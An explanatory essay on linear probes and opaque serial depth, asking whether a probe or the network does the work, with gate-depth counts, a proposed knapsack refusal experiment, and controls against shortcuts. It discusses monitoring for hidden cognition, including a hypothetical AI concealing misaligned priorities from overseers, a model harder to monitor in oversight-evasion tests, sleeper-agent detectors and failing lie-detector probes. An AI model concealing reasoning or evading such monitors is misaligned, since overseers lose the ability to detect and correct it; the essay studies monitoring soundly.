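# Depth budgets in linear probing: how much of the computation a model must do before a linear readout can give the answer

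## What a linear probe does, and the question about who solved the problem

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether the network holds some piece of information in an easily readable form. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. Researchers have used linear probes to look for the class of an image, the gender of a user described in a prompt, and signs that a language model is about to misbehave.

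Those targets need little or no problem-solving. A probe's success is harder to interpret when the target is the answer to a problem that takes work. If a linear probe gives the right answer to an optimisation puzzle, either the network solved it, the probe solved it, or neither did and the answer was predictable from some easier clue. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask how many serial steps the problem needs, where a serial step is a piece of computation that cannot start until an earlier piece has finished. We also have to ask about the depth budget, which is how those steps are divided between the network and the probe.

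### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list, which is the input to the next layer. These lists are the network's activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer keeps one vector of activations for each token, often several thousand numbers long. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. Interpretability researchers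 call this running total the residual stream, and probes on language models usually read from it.

A forward pass is one run of the model from the input text to a prediction of the next token. Its length does not depend on how hard the question is, so a model with 32 layers uses all 32 for both "2 + 2" and a scheduling problem. Within the pass, information moves up through the layers and along to later tokens, but never from a late layer back to an early one. The model can get around this by writing down an intermediate result, which joins the input and is available from the first layer of the next forward pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this observation into a measure. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable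 intermediate step, such as a written token.

Counting that length in layers is a bit imprecise, because "layer" has no strict definition. It is unclear, for example, whether a normalisation step counts as a layer or whether attention is deeper than a plain multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count gates in a circuit. Each gate performs one simple operation on at most two numbers, and the depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding n numbers then takes a depth of about log₂ n, since a circuit can add many pairs at once, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. A forward pass of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, is at most 4,490 gates deep in the version with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. A different circuit for the same function might be shallower.

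Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later gave a rule of thumb. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, put the depth of a standard transformer at roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

gates, where L is the number of layers, d the length of the activation vector, S the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 8,192 tokens, this gives 78 gates per layer and about 2,500 in all. Doubling the layers doubles the depth; doubling the length of the text adds a single gate to each layer.

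Some designs avoid this limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its activations back in as input without turning them into words. In both, depth grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For an ordinary transformer, though, the number of layers is a fair measure of how much serial work one pass can do.

### The probe and its one step

Take the activation vector h at one layer and one token position. A linear probe for a yes-or-no question computes

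w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and answers yes if the total is above zero. The w's are the probe's weights, one for each activation, and the bias b shifts the point at which the answer tips from no to yes. A device of this kind, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a fixed value and 0 otherwise, is a threshold unit. When the question has several possible answers, the probe has a row of weights and a bias for each, and computes softmax(Wh + b). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the most probable answer wins.

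The name and this softmax formula go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Working with image classifiers, they found that the classes become easier to separate linearly with depth, even though the networks were not explicitly trained to do this in their middle layers. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images and a probe on the last block misclassified 31%, with an almost unbroken decline in between.

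To train a probe, a researcher runs the frozen network on inputs with known answers, stores h for each, and adjusts w and b until the probe's outputs fit the answers as well as possible. This fitting problem is usually convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum.

A good fit on the training examples proves very little, because a probe with 4,096 weights and only 1,000 examples can match almost any set of labels, even random ones. The relevant score is accuracy on examples kept out of training. Järviniemi (2024), in *An experiment on hidden cognition*, trained linear probes on 1,000 examples and tested them on 500 others, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. The probes read the residual stream at the first token of the model's reply. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, describes probes that instead read every token separately,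 only the last token, or an average over several.

A threshold unit responds when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold. If a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1, it detects "both" at a threshold of 1.5 and "at least one" at a threshold of 0.5. No choice of weights and threshold detects "exactly one". Each weight must exceed the threshold for the unit to respond to either input alone, and the threshold cannot be negative, or the unit would respond when both inputs are 0. The sum of the weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly responds when both inputs are 1.

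An earlier layer can remove the difficulty by combining the inputs to compute "both". The unit then only has to add the two inputs, subtract twice the value of "both", and compare the result with 0.5.

Probing a language model works the same way on a larger scale. A probe on the residual stream after layer 16 receives only what the first 16 layers have computed, so the model and probe together form a network with 16 layers and one readout step. In the 32-layer example above, those 16 layers have a depth of 1,248 gates. The probe's weighted sum of 4,096 numbers adds 12 more, because a gate in Sheffield and colleagues' definition may compute any function of two numbers, so the gates that do the adding can also do the multiplications and the final comparison. The readout therefore accounts for about 1% of the total depth.

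This budget applies to a single forward pass. If the model has already written out some reasoning, activations at later tokens build on that text and can depend on a much longer serial computation. To learn what the model computed without writing out its reasoning, an experimenter has to read the activations before the model writes anything useful.

### An experiment with a knapsack

This matters to people who supervise AI systems because a model can compute something that it does not say. Colognese (2024), in *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, used the term hidden cognition for work that a model does toward some output and that an overseer cannot detect from its inputs and outputs alone. One example is an AI that runs a city's energy grid and begins to put its own operational efficiency ahead of the city's needs, concealing this because its overseers would disapprove. Overseers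 who read only its messages would not discover the problem until something went wrong, but reading its activations might reveal it earlier.

The concern became more practical when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, but said that it still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named activation monitoring as one possible remedy, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", as quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Why Astra is harder to monitor is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues think that a deeper architecture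 may be part of the reason. Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Linear probes are a form of activation monitoring that takes little compute. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes linear detectors on the middle layers of models that researchers had trained to misbehave on certain prompts. The detectors picked out the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour. It remained unclear whether they would do as well on deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

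Recognising a dangerous prompt may take little computation. In early 2024 a commenter under Colognese's post proposed an experiment on something that looks more like thinking. Suppose that a model produces deceptive reasoning, and its developers train it to stop, either by penalising the reasoning or by showing it honest continuations. Has the training removed the reasoning, or only its appearance in the output? Deception is hard to define and measure, so the commenter put a well-defined puzzle in its place:

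1. Fine-tune a pre-trained language model on correct answers until it is good at the 0-1 knapsack problem, with around ten items.
2. Train a probe that takes the model's activations and outputs the solution.
3. Train the model to refuse, so that it answers every knapsack problem with an apology.
4. Check whether the probe still gives the solution.

The 0-1 knapsack problem is to find the most valuable selection of items that a bag with a weight limit can carry. Each item has a weight and a value, and is either packed whole (1) or left out (0). Suppose the limit is 5 kg. Item A weighs 4 kg and is worth $9, item B weighs 3 kg and is worth $6, and item C weighs 2 kg and is worth $4. Item A has the highest value and the highest value per kilogram, so choosing by either measure selects it first, and then nothing else fits. Items B and C together weigh exactly 5 kg and are worth $10, so the solution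 is 0, 1, 1. The number of possible selections doubles with each added item, from 8 for three items to 1,024 for ten.

The proposal didn't specify the form of the probe's output. The obvious choice is ten threshold units, each indicating whether one item goes in the bag. Per-item accuracy can then be misleading. If each unit is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the probe gets the whole selection right on only about 35% of problems. Many items are also obviously good or bad choices, so a decent per-item score may be easy to get.

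Step 4 is also inconclusive if the old probe fails, because refusal training might only have changed how the activations encode the answer. A freshly trained probe could then still find it. Even if the fresh probe failed, the model might hold the answer in a form that no linear probe can read.

Another commenter doubted the choice of puzzle, since a model has no natural reason to refuse a knapsack problem, and suggested using a task that a model might decline from the start. The commenter still predicted that the probe would keep fairly high accuracy after the refusal training, as did the proposer. Järviniemi later tried something similar on a small scale. He asked a model for the median of seven numbers, then asked again with a note that the answer would help with a harmful plan, which made the model refuse. Probes for the correct answer did about equally well in both cases. He described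 this as a brief look and gave no figures. The refusal also came from the wording of the prompt, so the result does not show whether *training* a model to refuse would remove the computation.

The two commenters expected the same result but disagreed about what it would mean. The proposer thought that if the problem is hard enough, a working probe shows that the model has done nearly all the work of solving it. The other commenter thought the probe may be reading something that merely correlates with the answer. A third view, from the research literature on probing, is that a probe's accuracy measures how accessible the answer is to a linear readout at that layer but doesn't show how the answer got there.

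## The view that the model must have done nearly all the work

The reasoning behind the knapsack experiment was that solving a hard problem requires computation, which either the network or the probe must do. A linear probe can do almost none of it, so if the probe consistently gives the right answer, the network must have done nearly all of it.

The argument covers only problems that are hard in the sense of computational complexity, which studies how the computation a problem needs grows with the size of its input. A question can be hard for a language model because it is ambiguous or obscure, yet need very little computation.

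The argument also doesn't depend on which feature the probe picks up, because it is about how much computation has taken place. The other commenter had pointed to research showing that probes trained without labelled answers often pick up a feature other than the intended one. The proposer didn't dispute this but thought it was irrelevant to the claim.

### A remainder that seems to require factoring

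The proposer's main example, which they called extreme and unrealistic, is about factoring. In this example, a network receives only n, the product of two large primes, and a linear probe can read off p mod 3, the remainder when the smaller prime p is divided by 3. The proposer concluded that the network must be doing a lot of the computation needed to factor n.

The probe can't use the remainder of n instead, even though that remainder is easy to find by adding up the digits of n and dividing the sum by 3. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and n mod 3 depends only on whether p and q leave the same one.

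| n | Factors | n mod 3 | p mod 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 7 × 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 55 | 5 × 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 77 | 7 × 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 35 | 5 × 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both 91 and 55 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, but their smaller factors, 7 and 5, leave remainders of 1 and 2. Similarly, 77 and 35 both leave a remainder of 2, and their smaller factors are also 7 and 5. Large primes split almost evenly between remainders of 1 and 2, so a probe with access only to n mod 3 would be right about the smaller factor's remainder about half the time.

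One remainder gives only a little information about p, and it might conceivably be easier to find than p itself. Several remainders together, however, would determine p. Suppose n = 77 and we know that p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. Then p must be 7, 22, 37 or a later number in that sequence, and only 7 is below the square root of 77. For the 2,048-bit numbers common in RSA encryption, the remainders for about 130 small divisors would be enough. Any method that quickly found the remainder for every small divisor would therefore also factor n quickly.

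Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Theorists write the running time of factoring methods as L[a, c], which is roughly

exp(c · (ln n)^a · (ln ln n)^(1−a)).

The time grows exponentially in the number of digits when a = 1 and polynomially when a = 0. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved that one method has an expected running time of L[1/2, 1]. In November 2026 Google published a paper in which Cogentic, its system of AI agents, presents a proof of L[1/3, 105] for another method. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reported that the files for checking that proof by computer were still to come. Both figures are upper bounds on how long factoring can take, so they don't rule out a much faster method. There were rumours that month that an AI lab had found a polynomial-time method, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA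 encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that the Anthropic paper at the centre of the rumours didn't concern RSA.

### Total work and serial steps

A problem can take a lot of work without taking many serial steps. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit semiprime from an old public challenge. This took about 4,900 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). It finished in about two weeks because the equivalent of about 350 processors ran in parallel on average.

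The proposer did not specify which of these measures "work" referred to, but a linear probe does little by either one. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the activation vector has 5,376 numbers, so a yes-or-no probe does 5,376 multiplications and about as many additions. The network does very roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, about five million times as many as the probe does.

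Still, a few thousand parallel operations are enough to answer some questions. If 5,000 of the activations were yes-or-no votes, a probe with equal weights and a threshold of 2,500 could find the majority by itself. The answer depends on all 5,000 votes, but computing it takes only one weighted sum. The proposer's argument works only if the problem needs more than a weighted sum, as it would if it required many serial steps.

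### Nine layers out of ten

The proposer acknowledged that if a problem needs ten layers, and the network supplies nine and the probe supplies the tenth, then the network hasn't strictly solved the problem by itself. The proposer considered this close enough, since the network has still done everything except the last steps.

The factoring example gives an idea of how little the probe's last step can be. Suppose that the network has found p and holds it in binary, with one activation for each digit. A linear probe still can't read p mod 3. The primes 7, 13 and 19 leave a remainder of 1, while 5, 11 and 23 leave a remainder of 2. In binary they are:

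- 7 = 00111, 13 = 01101, 19 = 10011
- 5 = 00101, 11 = 01011, 23 = 10111

Each column has the same number of 1s in both rows, so whatever weights the probe puts on the digits, its scores for 7, 13 and 19 add up to the same total as its scores for 5, 11 and 23. The three scores in one row therefore can't all be above the threshold while the three in the other are all below it. If a network had factored n but stored p only in this form, the remaining computation would be more than a linear probe can do.

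The proposer did not claim that a working probe shows the network is "thinking about" p mod 3. The network might hold a related quantity for some other purpose, such as the remainder of p on division by 12, which for a prime above 3 can only be 1, 5, 7 or 11. If it had one activation for each of these values, a probe could report p mod 3 correctly by putting positive weights on 1 and 7 and negative weights on 5 and 11, even if nothing in the network ever used p mod 3. The network would still have had to get the information about p from somewhere, which is all the proposer's claim requires.

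That weaker claim is enough for the refusal experiment, which tests only whether the computation remains. The proposer also saw a safety problem in the missing tenth layer. If one linear layer can extract dangerous reasoning, the model may contain such a layer itself.

### The argument as an inequality

Let f be the function from inputs to correct answers, such as the function that takes n to p mod 3. Write D(f) for the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f with at most s gates. The network and the probe together form one circuit. If that circuit computes f with at most s gates, its depth can't be less than D(f). Hence

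depth of network + depth of probe ≥ D(f),

and so

depth of network ≥ D(f) − depth of probe.

The network's depth here is the number of layers up to the one the probe reads. If D(f) is 10 layers and the probe is one layer deep, the network's depth must be at least nine layers.

Training the probe doesn't change this. Fitting its weights may take far more computation than using them, but once they are fixed, the probe computes only one weighted sum for each new input. But the inequality depends on several other premises, any of which can fail to hold in an experiment.

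We need a value for D(f), but proofs that a problem needs depth are scarce. Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022) proved one for threshold circuits, in which each gate is a threshold unit with any number of inputs. They constructed a function on n bits that a circuit of depth d + 1 can compute using only AND and OR gates and a number of connections proportional to n. No threshold circuit of depth d can compute it with n^(1+γ) connections, where γ is a small positive number that shrinks exponentially as d grows. This gap between one depth and the next applies only to circuits with slightly more than n connections, and a language model has far more.

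Progress on lower bounds is slow even for threshold circuits of depth 2. For a decade, the best bounds covered only circuits whose number of gates grew more slowly than the square of the input length. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) extended them to circuits whose number of gates grows faster than the square.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by its AI model Claude of a much stronger bound of a different kind. The proof passed checks in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The bound concerns the permanent, a sum of products that resembles the determinant of a matrix. According to the theorem, no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the size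 of the matrix. This bounds the total work but gives no figure for depth, and transformers can also perform operations other than addition and multiplication.

Most uses of the inequality will therefore have to assume a lower bound, though the assumption may be quite reasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. An ordinary computer can solve such problems in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures no circuit can solve them in a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These conjectures concern how the required depth grows with problem size, so they don't give a specific lower bound for a knapsack problem with ten items.

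Without the limit on size, a lookup table would make every problem shallow. A circuit can compare its input with every possible input at once and return the stored answer for the one that matches. For an input of n bits, this takes a depth of only about n, but the number of gates grows exponentially with n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring the number of gates to be polynomial in the network's parameter count. Sheffield and colleagues instead set a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates, because "polynomial" has a clear meaning only for a family of growing networks. Their limit excludes a table for 100-bit inputs, which would need about 10³⁰ rows, but allows one for 60-bit inputs, which would need about 10¹⁸.

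Accuracy has to be close to perfect because a problem that is hard in general can be easy on most of the examples in a test set. Suppose that 60% of the semiprimes in a test have a factor below 100. A network could find p for these by trying all 25 primes below 100 in parallel, which takes little depth. If the probe guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be about 80%, even though neither the network nor the probe had factored any of the hard examples. Some lower bounds also apply at lower accuracy. For example, Hatami and colleagues' bound rules out even circuits that beat guessing by only a small margin, provided the inputs come from the distribution used in the proof.

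Finally, the inputs must be new to both the probe and the network. Keeping test examples out of the probe's training set isn't enough, because a model trained on text from late 2026 might have seen the factors of RSA-260 and could then retrieve p from memory.

### Counting gates

To put numbers into the inequality, we need to know what counts as one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two. The other applies a function to one number. The function must be smooth within each of a few ranges, like ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

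Many circuits can compute the same function, so for a network with S parameters Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth as

the minimum, over all circuits of size polynomial in S that compute the same function, of the longest path in the circuit.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest serial depth between points marked as interpretable. The tokens a model writes are such points, so the count restarts whenever it writes one.

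Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output.

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. The four units work in parallel, so the depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them in pairs, adds the two sums, and applies ReLU. This takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
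3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. This network has more than 9 operations, but no path passes through more than 9 of them.

A linear probe does what the output does in this example and then applies a threshold. For d activations, the multiplications take one step, the sum takes ⌈log₂ d⌉ steps and the threshold takes one more. The bias costs nothing, because it only moves the threshold. In the largest Gemma 3 model d is 5,376, and log₂ 5,376 is about 12.4, which rounds up to 13. The probe's depth is therefore 1 + 13 + 1 = 15. Here are the figures for all four models in the family, at the longest text that each accepts:

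| Gemma 3 model | Activations per token (d) | Depth of the network, at most | Depth of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,152 | 4,490 | 13 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 6,206 | 14 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 8,754 | 14 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 11,662 | 15 |

The network depths come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose rules also give the probe depths. In the 27B model, most of the 62 layers are 185 gates deep, so the probe adds about 8% of a layer's depth. The proposer's description of nine layers plus one overstated the probe's depth.

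Even halfway up, after 31 layers, the circuit in the 27B model is 5,824 gates deep, nearly 400 times as deep as the probe.

### A ceiling on what the network could do

The Gemma figures are upper bounds, so we can't conclude from a successful probe that the network has done thousands of serial steps of problem-solving. Finding the shallowest circuit for a given network is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote down one circuit that works and counted its depth.

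The count for the same model varies with the circuit used to compute it. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automatic calculator. Sheffield and colleagues reduce it to 1,954 by using more permissive gates that can each do several operations at once, packing two 16-bit activations into one 32-bit number, and running parts of the normalisation alongside other operations.

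A large depth count may not reflect a large capacity for reasoning. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, contains two normalisation procedures that repeat the same small calculation many times. Each procedure adds about 100 gates of depth, or about 12,200 in total over 61 layers. But each takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues think it clearly can't carry out dangerous reasoning. They treat the high figure as a flaw in their definition.

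A model may use little of its depth to compute an answer. The answer can then stay in the residual stream while later layers compute other things.

So the minimum amount of serial work that a probe's success demonstrates is D(f) minus the probe's own depth. If we had good reason to think that a problem needs 1,000 gates of depth, a working linear probe on Gemma 3 1B would show that the network supplied at least 987. The figure of 4,490 doesn't affect this minimum. Without a lower bound for the problem, we get no minimum, however deep the network is.

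The upper bound can also show that a problem is too deep for a linear probe to solve. If a problem needed a depth of 5,000 gates, no linear probe on a single forward pass of Gemma 3 1B could solve it, because the network and probe together reach at most 4,503. If a probe seemed to succeed, that would be evidence of a mistake, perhaps a flawed test set or a wrong belief about the problem.

This kind of check is more sensitive at early layers. After two layers of Gemma 3 27B, the network's depth is at most 389 gates, and a linear probe raises that limit to 404. If a probe there solved fresh instances of a supposedly very serial problem with perfect accuracy, the natural conclusion would be that the problem, at least at that size, has a solution of depth 404 or less. The network would still have done most of the computation, but the problem would have required less of it than the experimenter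 thought.

### Larger readouts

Everything so far depends on the readout being a single weighted sum. Researchers often use more powerful probes, which can do part of the computation themselves.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activations and the answer. On Gemma 3 27B, a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units has a depth of 1 + 13 + 1 = 15 gates. Combining those units into an answer adds 1 + 10 + 1 = 12, for a total of 27. The difference between 15 and 27 looks negligible compared with 11,662.

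The difference between a linear probe and an MLP probe matters more if we measure depth in layers of threshold units. A linear probe is one such layer, and an MLP probe with one hidden layer is roughly as powerful as two. If a problem needs only three layers, the MLP probe could do most of the computation. The MLP probe also has about 5.5 million weights, compared with 5,376 for the linear probe, so it has far more capacity to memorize answers or learn its own method from the training examples.

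An attention probe draws on every token in the text. In the version built by EleutherAI, each of several heads first computes a score for every token, by a weighted sum of that token's activations plus an adjustment for its position. A softmax turns the scores into shares. A separate weighted sum gives each token a value, and the probe adds up the values in proportion to the shares. On Gemma 3 27B, with eight heads and a text of 512 tokens, the count is:

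- 14 gates for the scores,
- 11 for the softmax,
- 13 for multiplying values by shares and adding over all tokens and heads,
- 1 for the threshold.

This makes 39 gates, still a small fraction of the network's depth. But the attention probe can compare tokens with each other, which a linear probe at one token can't do. Suppose a model has computed the value per kilogram of each item in a knapsack problem and stored each result at that item's token. The probe's softmax can then pick out the item with the highest ratio, a comparison the network may never have made.

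In EleutherAI's tests on one collection of datasets, probes with eight heads mostly did better than linear probes on the average of all tokens. Some of that gain may come from finding information that averaging had blurred, and some from computation inside the probe, but we can't separate the two from the accuracy figures alone.

At the extreme, a readout can be as large as the model it reads. For example, researchers make a natural language autoencoder by retraining a copy of a language model to describe the original's activations in words. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that adding one would usually at most triple the depth of the whole system. Such a readout may have as many serial steps available as the original model. If it correctly named the factors of n, the original model might have found them, or the retrained copy might have recovered n from the activations and factored it itself.

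## The view that the probe may be reading something correlated with the answer

Training only fits a probe's outputs to the labels, so the probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with them. A probe that gives the right solution to a knapsack problem may therefore be reading some other quantity that usually indicates the same items.

Jérémy Scheurer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raised this objection in the 2024 exchange. He thought a successful linear probe makes it more likely, but doesn't guarantee, that the model represents something interesting, perhaps the solution itself. The proposer's argument is about the amount of computation, so the objection is most serious when the correlated quantity is much easier to compute than the answer.

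### Truth and the word "not"

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann developed this objection in detail in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They considered probes that classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Such a probe learns to predict the labels people gave the statements, and in a limited dataset many properties coincide with those labels. Besides "true", these include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe that read any of these properties would do well on the test set.

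To test whether probes read something correlated with the answer, researchers trained them on LLaMA 30B with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. On a subject left out of training, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and the layer. The researchers then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, accuracy fell from about 82% to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe whose answers were unaffected by negation would have scored about 18%, so negation affected these probes' answers without reliably reversing them. Adding the original versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The probes were four-layer networks, so the low accuracy is probably not due to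 the readout being too simple.

Linear probes can fail in the same way, and the failure depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes were almost perfect on these statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds.

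An AUROC near 0 requires very consistent errors. We would expect them if the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together but have not yet combined this with the "not". A linear probe can't combine the two itself, because no single threshold unit can detect when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Some philosophers are less worried. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts that a probe may read a quantity z* instead of the intended z, but points out that "not all correlations are spurious" and that the activations still carry information about z indirectly. Similarly, neurons in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain uses their activity as information about objects.

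This is a good reply if the question is whether the activations carry information about z, which is one of Yetman's conditions for representation. It doesn't help much in deciding whether the model or the probe solved the problem, because information about an answer can be present before the answer has been computed. For example, a semiprime n carries complete information about its smaller factor even if no one has factored it.

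### Clues, leaks and partial solutions

A shortcut is any way to predict the answer that takes fewer serial steps than the intended solution. The simplest kind uses a surface clue in the text. If the true statements in a dataset tend to use different words from the false ones, counting how often each word appears may be enough to tell them apart.

Sometimes the input reveals the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Half were true answers from the default assistant, and half were false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Only the false answers came with an instruction to play a character, so a probe could label every answer correctly from the instruction alone. Several earlier lie detectors learned from datasets with the same flaw. To remove it, von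 Klinski and colleagues put both the true and the false answer to each question under the character's instruction.

For the knapsack problem, the more worrying shortcut is a partial solution. Suppose we rank the items by value per kilogram and pack from the top until the next item doesn't fit. This sounds like a serial procedure, but a network can do it in parallel. Item i goes in the bag if

(total weight of all items with at least as high a value per kilogram as item i, including i itself) ≤ weight limit.

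A network can compute every ratio at once, then compare every pair of ratios at once, then add up the weights for every item at once. This takes only a few layers, whether there are ten items or a thousand.

In the earlier three-item example, the ratio rule packs only item A and gets all three items wrong, but it does better on most problems. Suppose a ten-item problem has four items that are obviously worth packing, four that obviously aren't, and two close calls. The rule gets the eight easy items right, and even if it only guessed on the other two, it would average 90% accuracy per item.

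A probe that read the result of this rule would also spoil the refusal experiment. It might keep working after the refusal training because the model still compares ratios, even if the training had removed whatever search the model once ran for the close calls.

Poulis and colleagues included a comparable case in their tests. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is worded as a counting problem, but because it lists only two cities, the model can check two separate facts instead of counting. Linear probes could read the truth of such statements about as early in the network as the truth of simple facts. When the list had five cities and the model had to count, the truth of the statement became readable much later. A probe trained on the two-city statements had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82.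 The two-city probe had apparently learned to read something other than the result of a count.

The intended target and a rival can also coincide on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the instructions in the training data always prescribe the true answer, a probe cannot distinguish "true" from "prescribed". More test examples of the same kind don't help, because both readings fit them equally well. The experimenter needs examples where the true and prescribed answers differ.

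Von Klinski and colleagues made three sets of such examples. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets. A probe that tracks whether an answer follows instructions will prefer the wrong one. The second set separates truth from how likely the model is to produce an answer, and the third separates truth from what a character privately believes. The researchers tested eight linear probes from earlier work, and each failed on at least one set. A new probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed on all three.

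### Controls on the input

To check for clues and leaks with little compute, one can train the same probe on the input embedding, the vector the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. If the probe works there, the label was readable without any computation by the layers.

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, tested linear probes on Gemma 3 1B. The first probe classified sentences as positive or negative. At the embedding, it got all 48 test sentences right, even though their adjectives did not occur in training. Accuracy stayed at or near 100% through the model's 26 layers, dipping to about 96% towards the end. "Glorious" and "wonderful" are different tokens, but their vectors lie close together, so keeping the test words out of training did not prevent the probe from using word similarity as a shortcut.

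Leung then changed the label so that no single word determined it. Some sentences now contained a negation, which made "not terrible" positive and "not wonderful" negative. Accuracy on 64 test sentences rose from 50% at the embedding to 73% at layer 4, 88% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 8.

However, the baseline here is higher than 50%. A sentence is negative if it has a negative adjective or a negation, but not both. A threshold unit can't compute this rule exactly. The closest it can get is to call a sentence negative if it has at least one of the two, which is right for "wonderful", "terrible" and "not wonderful" and wrong only for "not terrible". If the four combinations are equally common, a probe that just adds up separate contributions from the words can therefore score 75%. This means there is fairly good evidence that the network has combined the adjective with the negation only from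 layer 5 onward. Even the perfect score at layer 8 doesn't demonstrate much serial work, since a couple of layers are enough to combine two words in this way.

In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima applied the embedding control to a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on a task in which some inputs contained a leak that the model could exploit for reward. Linear probes for the exploit reached an AUROC of 1.0 at every loop depth, but so did probes on the input embedding alone and probes on the model before reinforcement learning. A single bit recording whether the input contained the leak reached 0.99. The loops may have done plenty of computation, but a monitor could have detected this exploit just as well from the input embedding. Fatima argues that input controls should be mandatory when researchers probe looped models at different depths.

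Another common control is a classifier trained on the text alone, without the model. It usually relies on word counts, often weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more influence to words found in few texts. Several papers compare such controls with probes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels of cognitive demand. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sorts descriptions into ten emotions. *Structured but Silent* (2026) classifies requests by the capabilities they require, and includes a separate test of 220 requests with misleading wording.

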